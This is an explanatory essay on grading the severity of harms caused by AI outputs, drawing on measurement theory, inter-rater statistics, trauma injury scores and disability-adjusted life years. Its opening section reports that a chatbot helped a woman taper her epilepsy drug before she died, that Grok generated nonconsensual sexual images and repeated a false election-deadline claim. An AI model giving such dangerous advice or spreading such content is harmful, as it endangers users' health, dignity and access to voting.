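# Putting numbers on the severity of harms caused by AI outputs

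## What a severity scale for AI outputs would have to do

A severity scale grades how bad a harm is. Emergency doctors, hospitals and public health agencies have used such scales for decades, and researchers and regulators are now drafting them for harms involving AI. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts" from an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences. AI systems give wrong medical advice, produce sexual images of real people, help fraudsters and spread false claims. A scale that covers all of these has to place harms as different as a hospital stay, a humiliation and an emptied bank account relative to one another.

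### Four outputs

The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes the case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who used ChatGPT to help her cut her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, from 400 mg towards zero. Doctors said this was unsafe and could trigger seizures. Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her family is suing OpenAI, the chatbot's maker (see also Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*).

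The next output is a sexual deepfake, a realistic sexual picture of a private person that an image generator produces without that person's consent. Users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made such images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, according to figures cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a California mother who followed a caller's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, believing her daughter had been kidnapped, while her daughter was at work. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 and losses of $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint, which is far more than the mother lost.

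The last output is a false election claim that a million people see. In July 2024 Grok wrongly stated that ballot deadlines had passed in nine US states. The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and officials from four other states complained in a letter to X's owner, Elon Musk, that the claim had reached millions of people and that Grok had repeated it for more than a week.

Asked which output is worst, a doctor will probably choose the drug dose, because it can kill. An election official may choose the one that reached a million viewers, and a person whose picture is still circulating three years later could reasonably choose the picture. These people could agree on every fact and still rank the outputs differently, partly because they are counting different things and partly because they weigh death, shame, money and self-government differently. Careful definitions can resolve the disagreement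 about what to count, but not the disagreement about weights.

### What to count

Severity in the narrow sense is how bad a harm is for those it affects, regardless of how likely it is or how many people it reaches. Burden is severity multiplied by the number of people affected and by how long the harm lasts. Expected burden is burden multiplied by the chance that the output does harm at all. The numbers below are invented, and so is the 100-point scale used for the first column.

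| Output | Severity for one person | People harmed | Days | Burden | Chance of harm | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | 80 | 1 | 30 | 2,400 | 10% | 240 |
| Sexual deepfake | 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 90% | 36,000 |
| Cloned voice | 20 | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Election claim | 1 | 10,000 | 7 | 70,000 | 30% | 21,000 |

The harms rank differently on each measure, even though the judgments about each harm stay the same. The drug dose ranks first by severity and the election claim last. The election claim ranks first by burden. The deepfake ranks first by expected burden, and the drug dose falls to last.

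The order also changes easily with the assumptions. In the table, the wrong dose leads to a month in hospital. If it instead killed someone with 40 years left to live, severity would rise to 100 and duration to about 14,600 days. At the same 10% chance, the expected burden would be 146,000, four times that of the deepfake. The election row depends just as heavily on who counts as harmed. Its figure is based on 10,000 of the million viewers acting on the claim, for example by staying at home. Counting every viewer would make the burden a hundred times larger. In the Grok case the deadlines concerned changes to the candidates on the ballot, so an ordinary voter could hardly have acted on the error, and the officials wrote about its reach in their letter.

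The product does not account for reversibility. A bank can in principle refund a transfer, but nobody can recall every copy of an image or reverse a death. Gomez and colleagues therefore include irreversibility as a separate criterion for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They ask in turn whether responders can contain the harm, regain control, repair the technical damage and restore social conditions.

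Scales already in use often combine several of these quantities into one grade called severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reserves its top level of physical harm for more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, so a single death can never reach it, however bad it is for the person who dies. Gomez and colleagues also let the number of people affected raise the level. They suggest that one Grok deepfake might score 2 or 3 out of 5, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. This convention is fine as long as users know about it, but multiplying such a level by the number of victims counts the victims twice.

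A severity scale also has to specify whether it grades realised harm or potential harm. The two differ in a near miss. If a pharmacist spots the wrong dose and refuses to dispense it, the realised harm is nil, but the chatbot's output is exactly as dangerous as before. Gomez and colleagues describe a real near miss in which security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The realised harm was rated 2 to 3 and the potential harm 4 to 5.

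Much of the evidence about realised harm comes from AI incident databases, which collect public reports of alleged harms in which an AI system played a part. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Its definition of an incident includes near harm as well as harm.

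### What the numbers can mean

Every product in the table above depends on the assumption that 80 points is twice as bad as 40. Most severity scales don't justify this because they are ordinal, which means that level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unspecified amount. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The gap from 10 to 20 degrees equals the gap from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as money or days in hospital, which has equal steps and a true zero.

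Measurement theorists distinguish types of scale by how their values may be renumbered. On a ratio scale, one may multiply all the values by a positive constant, as in changing dollars to cents. On an interval scale, one may also add a constant. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is permitted. A statement about the scale is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted renumbering. Fisher (2004) takes this definition from the mathematician Fred Roberts in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*.

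Averages of ordinal levels fail this test. Fisher reproduces an example from Roberts, adapted here to two chatbots with three incidents each. Chatbot A's incidents are all level 4, and chatbot B's are levels 5, 4 and 1.

| Calculation | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3.33 | A |
| Mean, with levels numbered 3, 20, 50, 100, 200 | 100 | 101 | B |
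| Median level, under either numbering | level 4 | level 4 | tie |

Both numberings preserve the order of the levels, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one of them and cannot determine which chatbot does more harm on average. The medians can still be compared because they depend only on that order, but they do not reflect that B caused the most severe of the six incidents.

*Ordinal data* (2025), an essay on the statistics of such ratings, shows that a comparison of two groups is safe only when their cumulative distributions do not cross, meaning that one group is at least as bad at every cut-off on the scale. B has both the worst incident and the mildest one, so the curves cross and the comparison is not safe. In the essay's medical example, a death is worse than a heart attack, but the order alone is not enough to tell whether it is worse than two heart attacks, or five, or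 fifty.

OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, considers misleading results from averaging such ratings extremely unlikely with real data, though it notes that experts disagree. That is plausible for its example, people rating how sweet something tastes, but less so for harm. In the 272-expert survey, the top level for financial loss alone runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, a more than hundredfold range. When the steps between levels are very uneven and a few grave incidents are mixed with many trivial ones, the order of two averages can reverse. Fisher would estimate the spacing from the ratings themselves with a Rasch model, a statistical model of how raters use categories. This can show how far apart raters treat the levels, which may differ from how far apart the harms are.

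### Tests a scale has to pass

Two people who grade the same incident should give it the same grade. The usual measure of this inter-rater agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are good and those below 0.4 are poor.

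Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents into "negligible" and "serious". Both say negligible 93 times, both say serious once, and each says serious three times when the other says negligible. They agree on 94 of the 100 incidents. But each says negligible 96 times, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232 of the cases. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.22. If the incidents had split evenly, with 47 agreed as negligible, 47 agreed as serious and the same six disagreements, kappa would have been 0.88. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* demonstrates that kappa can even be negative when all the agreement falls in one category.

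Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 0.842, but kappa was 0.042. The paper recommends Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.881 for the same classifications.

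For severity grading, that advice is risky. In the invented example, AC1 would be about 0.94, yet the two raters agreed on only one of the seven incidents that at least one of them called serious. Anyone who relies on the scale to find serious incidents needs to know about this disagreement, which the low kappa reflects. The evaluators of the clinical trials had a similar problem. One put no trials in the community group, while the others put four and six there. It is better to publish the full table of grades, or at least to look at agreement category by category, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises.

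Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly refining definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators of AI incidents but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience.

A scale also needs validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, because raters can agree and all be wrong. The strongest check is whether its grades predict outcomes. If a scale is meant to measure danger to life, people with higher grades should die more often. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the severity ratings for self-driving car incidents reflect analysts' views of the implications for national security, which need not match how badly anyone was hurt. The paper calls for validated scales such as KABCO, the American crash scale that runs from property damage to death. It is much harder to name an outcome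 that good grades for the deepfake and the election claim should predict.

The remaining test is sensitivity to wording. An anchor is the description or example that defines a level, and changing it can change the grade given to the same harm. A scale whose anchors mention only deaths, injuries and dollars would put the deepfake near the bottom, and adding a sentence about dignity would move it up. Gomez and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared the Grok deepfakes with their scale's quantified descriptions in their own trial. Even the whole series reached only level 3, in several categories at once, although elsewhere in the paper they judged that the pattern reached 4 or 5. The descriptions did not cover distress or the violation of dignity.

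### Three uses

The least demanding use of a severity number is triage, or deciding what to look at first. A ranking is enough for triage if raters agree on cases near the cut-off for urgency. A team that handles level 5 first doesn't need to know whether level 5 is twice or fifty times as bad as level 4.

To track whether harm is growing or shrinking, a scale's grades must keep their meaning over the years. Otherwise, stricter rating will look like an increase in harm. Stable grades are enough for counting incidents at or above a fixed level, but severity-weighted totals, such as the monthly scores for self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, also require a ratio scale. Without one, the trend can depend on how the levels are numbered. For example, if one month has ten incidents at the lowest of five levels and the next has two at the highest, numbering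 the levels from 1 to 5 gives both months a total of 10, while numbering them from 0 to 4 gives totals of 0 and 8.

Comparing different kinds of harm is the hardest task for a severity scale because it also requires a common unit. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker in which each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, covering different kinds of harm and whether the harm was direct, indirect or inferred. Whether a 3 for lost privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical injury depends on an exchange rate between the two, like the one public health built for illness and death with the disability-adjusted life year. Gomez and colleagues call making such comparisons without stating the exchange rate "implicit commensuration" and warn that it favours whatever is easy to count, such as casualties and property damage. No fact about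 the four outputs determines the exchange rate, so people have to choose it. For this reason, Gomez and colleagues offer their own thresholds for decision-makers to debate and don't claim that the comparisons are neutral.

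## How trauma medicine scores injuries

Trauma medicine, the treatment of serious physical injury, has scored severity for more than fifty years, and researchers have checked the scores against deaths in hundreds of thousands of patients. It relies on two scales. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades each injury, and the Injury Severity Score (ISS) combines the grades of a patient's injuries into one number.

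### Grading one injury

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) came out of car-crash research. *The Abbreviated Injury Scale (1975 Revision)* explains that crash investigators had lacked a single comprehensive scale that both doctors and engineers would accept. A joint committee of the American Medical Association, the Society of Automotive Engineers and the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) began work on the AIS in 1969, according to AAAM's *History*. The committee published the scale in 1971, and AAAM has run it since 1973.

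The grades are 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximal). Injuries that the records describe too vaguely to grade are coded 9. In the early version, a grade 3 injury was severe but not life-threatening, a grade 4 injury was life-threatening but the patient would probably survive, and survival was uncertain with a grade 5 injury.

Coders read the patient's records and find the matching entry in a dictionary, which specifies the injury's type, location and grade, so they don't decide themselves how bad the injury is. The 2015 dictionary has more than 2,000 terms, according to *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults*. Coding requires such a detailed review of the records that hospitals don't routinely do it at admission.

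The experts who wrote the dictionary therefore judged severity themselves, settling the grades by consensus. According to *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)-2005 from AIS-1998*, they considered the energy of the impact, the extent of tissue damage, the threat to life, permanent impairment and the length of treatment. Each grade thus combines several aspects of severity before anyone does arithmetic with it. The experts have also revised the dictionary repeatedly, adding over 600 codes in 2005 alone, so anyone comparing grades across decades has to check which edition the coders used.

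Some uses of the AIS rely only on the order of its grades. For example, the European Union counts a road injury as serious if the person's worst injury is grade 3 or higher, according to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*.

### Combining several injuries

Most people who die in car crashes have injuries to more than one part of the body, and the AIS has no grade for the whole person. Baker, O'Neill and colleagues (1974), in *The Injury Severity Score*, proposed one. A coder takes the highest grade in each of six body regions (head and neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs and pelvis, and external), keeps the three highest of these, squares them and adds the squares:

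ISS = A² + B² + C²

*A Comprehensive Model for Trauma Research Design* works through the case of a person with five injuries.

| Injury | Region | Grade | Contribution to ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major liver laceration | Abdomen | 4 | 16 |
| Major kidney laceration | Abdomen | 4 | none |
| Bleeding around the brain | Head and neck | 3 | 9 |
| Deep tongue laceration | Face | 2 | 4 |
| Multiple abrasions | External | 1 | none |
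| Total | | | 29 |

The kidney injury doesn't add to the score because the liver injury already represents the abdomen, and the abrasions don't because they are in the fourth-worst region. The maximum score is 75, which results from grade 5 injuries in three regions or, under the present rules, a single grade 6 injury.

Trauma researchers commonly call a score above 15 serious. A person whose only injury is grade 3 scores 9, so they count as seriously injured under the European rule but not under this one.

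Baker and colleagues derived the formula from 2,128 people killed or hospitalized in road crashes, covering all such cases at eight Baltimore hospitals in 1968 and 1969. At the time, AIS coders gave grades of 6 to 9 to anyone who died within 24 hours, whatever their injuries. Using those grades to predict death would have been circular, so the researchers first dropped them and coded the dead as if the outcome were unknown. AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* now states that grade 6 is not a code for a patient who died.

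Pathologists had performed autopsies on 74% of those who died, and the researchers used the autopsy findings for grading wherever they had them. Autopsies can reveal injuries that doctors would miss in a survivor, so using them may have made the link between grades and death look somewhat stronger than it was.

The grade of a patient's worst injury was a poor guide to survival on its own. Among people whose worst injury was grade 4, 6% died if they had at most a grade 1 injury in a second region, but 60% died if the second region also had a grade 4 injury. Among people whose worst injury was grade 5, the death rate ranged from 22% to 100%, so some patients with a worst grade of 4 were more likely to die than some with a worst grade of 5.

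Adding the grades didn't solve the problem, because a 4 with a 3 and a 5 with a 2 both total 7 but had different death rates. The designers of the AIS had warned against averaging grades because the relationship between them was "almost certainly non-linear". Baker and colleagues reasoned that the simplest non-linear relationship is quadratic, so they tried adding the squares of the grades. A 5 alone and a 4 with a 3 both give 25, and their death rates were similar, at 22% and 24%. Including a third body region improved the fit, but a fourth made no appreciable difference.

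The resulting score accounted for 49% of the variation in mortality, compared with 25% for the highest grade alone. No patient under 50 with a score below 10 died. Age mattered a great deal at the lower scores. Among people who scored 10 to 19, those aged 70 and over died at more than eight times the rate of those under 50. The researchers left age out of the score so that it would describe the injuries rather than the patient.

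### What the arithmetic distorts

AIS grades are ordinal, but squaring them treats a grade 5 injury as 25/16, or about 1.6, times as bad as a grade 4 injury, a ratio that depends entirely on how the grades were numbered. If the committee had numbered its top survivable level 6 instead of 5, a critical injury alone would score 36 and would no longer equal a grade 4 injury combined with a grade 3 injury (16 + 9 = 25). Only similar death rates could justify treating the two cases as equal.

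The evidence for that equality was weaker than it looked. The 24% was the death rate for everyone whose two worst regions were graded 4 and 3, including people with a third injury. Of these people, 18% died if the third injury was grade 2 or lower, and 43% died if it was another grade 3 (breakdown reproduced in Dehouche, 2022, *The injury severity score*). On the final three-region formula, people graded 4, 3 and 3 score 34, the same as people with a 5 and a 3, of whom 59% died.

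Later studies found bigger gaps. Russell, Halcomb and colleagues (2004), in *Differences in mortality predictions between injury severity score triplets*, examined 5,946 patients at one trauma service, of whom 2,223 had a score that two different sets of grades can produce. These are the six scores with the most striking differences:

| ISS | Grades | Died | Other grades | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
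| 25 | 5, 0, 0 | 20.6% | 4, 3, 0 | 0% |
| 27 | 5, 1, 1 | 28.6% | 3, 3, 3 | 7.4% |
| 29 | 5, 2, 0 | 30.3% | 4, 3, 2 | 4.6% |
| 33 | 5, 2, 2 | 6.7% | 4, 4, 1 | 50% |
| 34 | 5, 3, 0 | 45.2% | 4, 3, 3 | 4.3% |
| 41 | 5, 4, 0 | 60% | 4, 4, 3 | 11.1% |

The difference at 29 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one at 33 is in the opposite direction from the rest. Some of these groups were probably small. But *Different AIS triplets* (Aharonson-Daniel, Giveon and colleagues, 2006) found the same problem in 35,827 patients at ten hospitals. Among people with identical scores, the odds of dying were 2.3 to 7.4 times higher in the group with the higher single grade. The paper recommends publishing the three grades along with the score, which would let readers see how patients with the same score differ.

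The formula can also reverse the order of two patients for no medical reason. In an example from Dehouche, one patient has injuries graded 4, 4 and 0, for a score of 32, and another has 5, 2 and 2, for a score of 33. If treatment improves each patient's worst injury by one grade, the first has 4, 3 and 0, for a score of 25, and the second has 4, 2 and 2, for a score of 24. The second patient, who was ahead in the queue, is now behind the first.

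Cubing the injury grades works about as well as squaring them. When Dehouche recalculated the results from the 1974 data, the correlation with mortality was 0.77 for plain sums and 0.92 for sums of either squares or cubes. Cubes did better on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the death rate. That advantage is not very persuasive, because the calculation used only twelve combinations of grades and cubes give each combination its own score, which tends to raise mutual information. More generally, Dehouche advises using the ISS to rank patients, not as a measurement of how the body responds to injury.

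### Counting the second injury in a region

The patient with the lacerated liver and kidney would have the same score if the kidney were uninjured. Turner Osler, an American trauma surgeon, and colleagues proposed the New Injury Severity Score (NISS) in 1997 to correct this. It adds the squares of the severity scores for the three worst injuries, wherever they are in the body, so this patient's score becomes 16 + 16 + 9 = 41 instead of 29.

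The change has made surprisingly little difference to predictions of death. Researchers usually compare such scores by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of the Ability to Predict Mortality*, pooled 11 studies and obtained an AUC of 0.901 for the old score and 0.910 for the new one, though only five of the studies covered the new score. At the cut-offs those studies used, the new score flagged 71% of the patients who died and 13% of survivors, compared with 64% and 7% for the old score.

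*Predictive performance of ISS and NISS for clinical outcomes* (Säkkinen, Partio and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores in 1,112 severely injured patients at a Finnish hospital. The new score was higher than the old one for 76% of them, typically by 9 points. Its AUC for death was 0.777, against 0.752 for the old score, a difference that could easily be chance. The new score was worse at predicting who would need a blood transfusion. Both AUCs for death are lower than in the pooled studies, probably in part because the registry excluded mild cases, which are the easiest to tell apart from fatal ones.

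The largest comparison found almost no benefit from squaring and adding three grades instead of using only the worst one. *A comparison of the Injury Severity Score* (Cook, Weddle and colleagues, 2014) used records of 337,359 American patients. The AUC was 0.851 for the old score, 0.856 for the new one and 0.854 for the worst injury alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Baltimore results, because only 3.5% of these patients died and their median score was 9, the score of a single grade 3 injury. Relatively few of them were likely to have the dangerous combinations of injuries that the formula is meant to capture.

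The model in *A Trauma Mortality Prediction Model Based on the Anatomic Injury Scale* (Osler, Glance and colleagues, 2008) did better, with an AUC of 0.888. It replaces the experts' grades with a severity for each injury estimated from mortality data, then combines a patient's five worst injuries into a probability of death. It still uses the AIS dictionary to identify injuries. Cook and colleagues, who included Baker and Osler, concluded that the ISS should be "laid to rest", but trauma registries still use it.

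### Whether coders agree

*Field Application and Research Development of the Abbreviated Injury Scale* (1971) reported "better than 80% accuracy" among multiple users. Later findings depend heavily on who does the coding and how agreement is measured. *Interobserver variability of injury severity assessment in polytrauma patients* (Bolierakis, Schick and colleagues, 2021) summarises several earlier studies. In one from Queensland, six trained coders assessed 120 cases, and two coders had only a 39% chance of agreeing on an AIS code. Yet their overall injury scores agreed very closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.9. (This statistic gives partial credit for near agreement and reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly.) Overall scores can agree when codes differ because different codes can carry the same grade, and many injuries never enter the total. Training doesn't guarantee such close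 agreement. In a Norwegian study, ten certified coders who scored 50 cases reached an intraclass correlation of only 0.51.

Bolierakis and colleagues asked 54 clinicians, mostly surgeons, to grade ten cases without the dictionary. Their agreement on the ISS was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and their grades matched the expert coder's for 32% of the injuries. They agreed fairly well on the worst injury to the limbs (0.55) and hardly at all on the worst injury to the head and neck (0.06). More experienced clinicians did not consistently agree more. The studies' cases and statistics differ too much for an exact comparison, but clinical experience is evidently a poor substitute for a detailed dictionary.

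Coders at different hospitals can score the same injuries differently, even when they use the dictionary. Gunning, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-rater reliability of the Abbreviated Injury Scale scores*, gave the records of 150 patients with head injuries to trained coders in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 within hospitals and from 0.59 to 0.70 across them. The Dutch coders assigned grade 4 or higher to an average of 92 patients, compared with about 70 at each of the other hospitals.

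Random coding errors matter little when comparing groups. An audit of one hospital's records, *Injury coding in a national trauma registry*, found that poor coding had not shifted the median scores. Consistent differences between hospitals matter more because they don't average out. A hospital whose coders give higher severity scores to the same injuries will appear to have more severely injured patients, and its death rate will look better than it should.

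### What validation against death leaves out

A score that predicts death well can still be a bad measure of what an injury does to a survivor. Baker and colleagues recognised this in 1974 and called for research on days of disability, lasting impairment, and symptoms six and twelve months after the injury. In the Finnish comparison, the old score was much worse at predicting even a simple outcome among survivors, a long hospital stay (AUC 0.654), than at predicting death.

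AAAM's researchers developed a separate Injury Impairment Scale for the impairment that remains a year after an injury. According to *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement*, 35 experts agreed on a value from 0 to 6 for each injury in the AIS, considering movement, thinking, appearance, the senses, sexual function and pain. These values are forecasts based on the type of injury, but two people with the same injury can fare very differently. *The University of Queensland study of physical and psychological outcomes* makes this point about people with the same severity rating. Some of the difference is unrelated to the injury. *Pre-Trauma Pain Is the Strongest Predictor of Persistent Enhanced Pain Patterns* found that, among patients with severe trauma at one centre, pain before the accident was the best predictor of lasting pain.

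The AIS codes only damage to the body, so it leaves out psychological injury. A driver who leaves a crash physically unhurt but can't sleep or get into a car for a year has no injury to code. Public health agencies assign disability weights to such conditions, but these weights are based on people's judgments about health rather than on a count of deaths.

### Which AI harms have a hard outcome

Researchers could correct, rank and partly replace the injury scores because they knew whether each patient had lived or died. Survival is a hard outcome, meaning that independent observers will record it the same way and that it doesn't depend on the grade. Baker and colleagues lost track of only 28 of their 2,128 patients, and the medical examiner's files made it unlikely that many of those had died. Their sample also included survivors, without whom they could not have calculated a death rate.

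Wrong medical advice comes closest to meeting this condition. Death and hospital admission are hard outcomes, and Bowen Wan's death is on record. But researchers testing whether a severity grade for advice predicts such outcomes would also need to follow people who received equally bad advice and came to no harm. Those people have little reason to report the advice, and many will not know it was wrong.

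Fraud losses can be measured in dollars, which are a ratio scale. But complaints to the police or the FBI leave out most people who recognised the scam and hung up, and the money that the California mother lost does not measure her fear for her daughter. For the false election claim, officials can count the ballots cast, but they cannot tell which people didn't vote because of the claim.

The sexual deepfake has no comparable outcome. Researchers could ask victims about their symptoms after six and twelve months, as Baker and colleagues wanted for crash survivors. The answers would be useful but would depend on the questions chosen. Researchers would also first have to find the victims, some of whom don't know the pictures exist.

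## How public health weighs illness against death

Deafness, depression and back pain seldom kill directly, so researchers cannot check severity grades for them against deaths, as they did with the injury scores. Governments still have to compare such conditions with fatal ones when they divide a health budget. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) expresses illness and death in a single unit, a year of healthy life lost. It first appeared in a World Bank report in 1993 and is now the main measure in the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the health lost to diseases, injuries and risk factors worldwide.

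### One unit for illness and death

A population's DALYs have two parts, one for early death and one for ill health. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, calculate them as follows:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

Years lived with disability = people affected × disability weight × duration in years

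"Disability" here covers any loss of health, even a brief one. The disability weight measures the severity of that loss, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The Global Burden of Disease study sets remaining life expectancy at the longest on record in any country for people the same age as the person who died. A death at 30 therefore counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one.

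Suppose 1,000 people live for a year with a condition weighted at 0.05, about the weight of moderate anaemia. Together they lose 1,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 50 DALYs. One person who dies with 50 years left to live also loses 50 DALYs, so the two harms count equally.

*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) gives weights for 235 health states. The last column below shows how many people would have to spend a year in each state to match one death that loses 50 years of life.

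| Health state | Weight | People for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 0.004 | 12,500 |
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 1,667 |
| Moderate anxiety disorder | 0.133 | 376 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 267 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 126 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 76 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 64 |

A mild harm can therefore outweigh several deaths if it reaches enough people. If a false alarm gave a million people mild anxiety for a week, the loss would be 1,000,000 × 0.030 × 7/365, or about 575 DALYs. That equals 11 or 12 deaths with 50 years of life lost in each. The weight has an uncertainty interval of 0.018 to 0.046, which gives a range of about 7 to 18 deaths. If a week of worry doesn't qualify as an anxiety disorder, the loss is zero, because there is no weight for ordinary worry in a healthy person.

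Some people will deny that any amount of mild anxiety can be as bad as a death. The formula can't settle this, because it rests on the moral assumption that losses can be added up across people. In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, an early critique, Anand and Hanson argue that measuring burden and allocating resources are separate tasks that need different information, and that it is inequitable to allocate resources by minimising total DALYs. Economists can accept this criticism and still use such units. Turner and colleagues describe "severity modifiers", which give extra value to health gains for people who are very ill. Economists developed these for the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a related measure that counts healthy life gained instead of lost.

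### A panel of ten experts

The burden column in the opening table of the four AI outputs came from the same kind of multiplication, but with made-up severities. Disability weights replace those made-up numbers, so the usefulness of the calculation depends on where the weights come from.

*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten health professionals weighted 483 consequences of disease and injury for the 1996 revision of the study. *Disability Weights*, a forum post on the method, describes how the experts met in Geneva and first agreed on weights for 22 indicator conditions. They then weighted the remaining conditions by comparing them with these 22.

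The panel set the indicator weights with person trade-offs, which are questions about how many people in one situation matter as much as a given number in another. In one version, a panel member compares giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life with giving an extra year to a larger number of blind people. If the member considers 2,000 blind people equivalent, a year lived blind counts as half a healthy year, and blindness gets a weight of 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. In the other version, the member compares the extra year for 1,000 healthy people with curing some number of blind people for a year. If the answer is again 2,000, the weight is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

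Many people object to the first question. Anyone who believes that extending a blind person's life is worth as much as extending anyone else's will answer 1,000, which gives blindness a weight of zero, as if it were no loss. The same person may consider a cure very valuable and so give blindness a substantial weight on the second question. For such a person the two questions measure different things, so averaging the answers does not resolve the conflict.

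A panel of ten might also be unrepresentative. The forum post reports that nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise and that their average answers correlated well with the Geneva weights. But experts who agree with one another may still disagree with the public. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) summarises a Zimbabwean study in which local health professionals ranked the 22 indicator conditions much as the Geneva panel had, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between the professionals and the general public was only 0.34.

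### Asking the public who is healthier

For the 2010 round, Salomon, Vos and colleagues replaced the panel with surveys of the public (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 people from 167 countries answered online.

The researchers first grouped 1,160 consequences of disease and injury into 220 health states. They described each state briefly in everyday words, focusing on symptoms and what the person could no longer do. For example, the description of metastatic cancer is "has severe pain, extreme fatigue, weight loss and high anxiety" (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China*). Clinical experts decide which state best matches each consequence. According to *Ignored and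 undervalued in public health*, a review of research on syphilis, the aim is to give the same disfigurement or cognitive impairment the same weight whatever disease caused it.

Respondents then made paired comparisons. Each person in the household surveys received 15 random pairs of descriptions and said which of the two people described was healthier. This is much easier than a person trade-off, and people without any schooling could answer. They made up 43% of the sample in Bangladesh.

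A single answer only puts two states in order. To estimate the distances between states, the researchers used probit regression, a statistical method that infers distance from how much respondents disagree. If they split evenly over which of two people is healthier, the method treats the two states as equally severe. If nearly all of them choose the same person, it places the states far apart. In symbols:

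P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(h_A − h_B)

Here h is the level of health that the model assigns to a state, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference in levels into a probability. A difference of 0 corresponds to 50% of respondents choosing A as healthier, 0.5 to 69%, and 1 to 84%. So if 69% call A healthier than B and 69% call B healthier than C, the model predicts that 84% will call A healthier than C. The regression finds the levels that best fit all 379,492 answers.

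The model assumes that people disagree because two states are close in severity. They might instead disagree because half think deafness is far worse than back pain and half think the opposite, or because a description is confusing. In all of these cases, the model would give deafness and back pain nearly equal severity.

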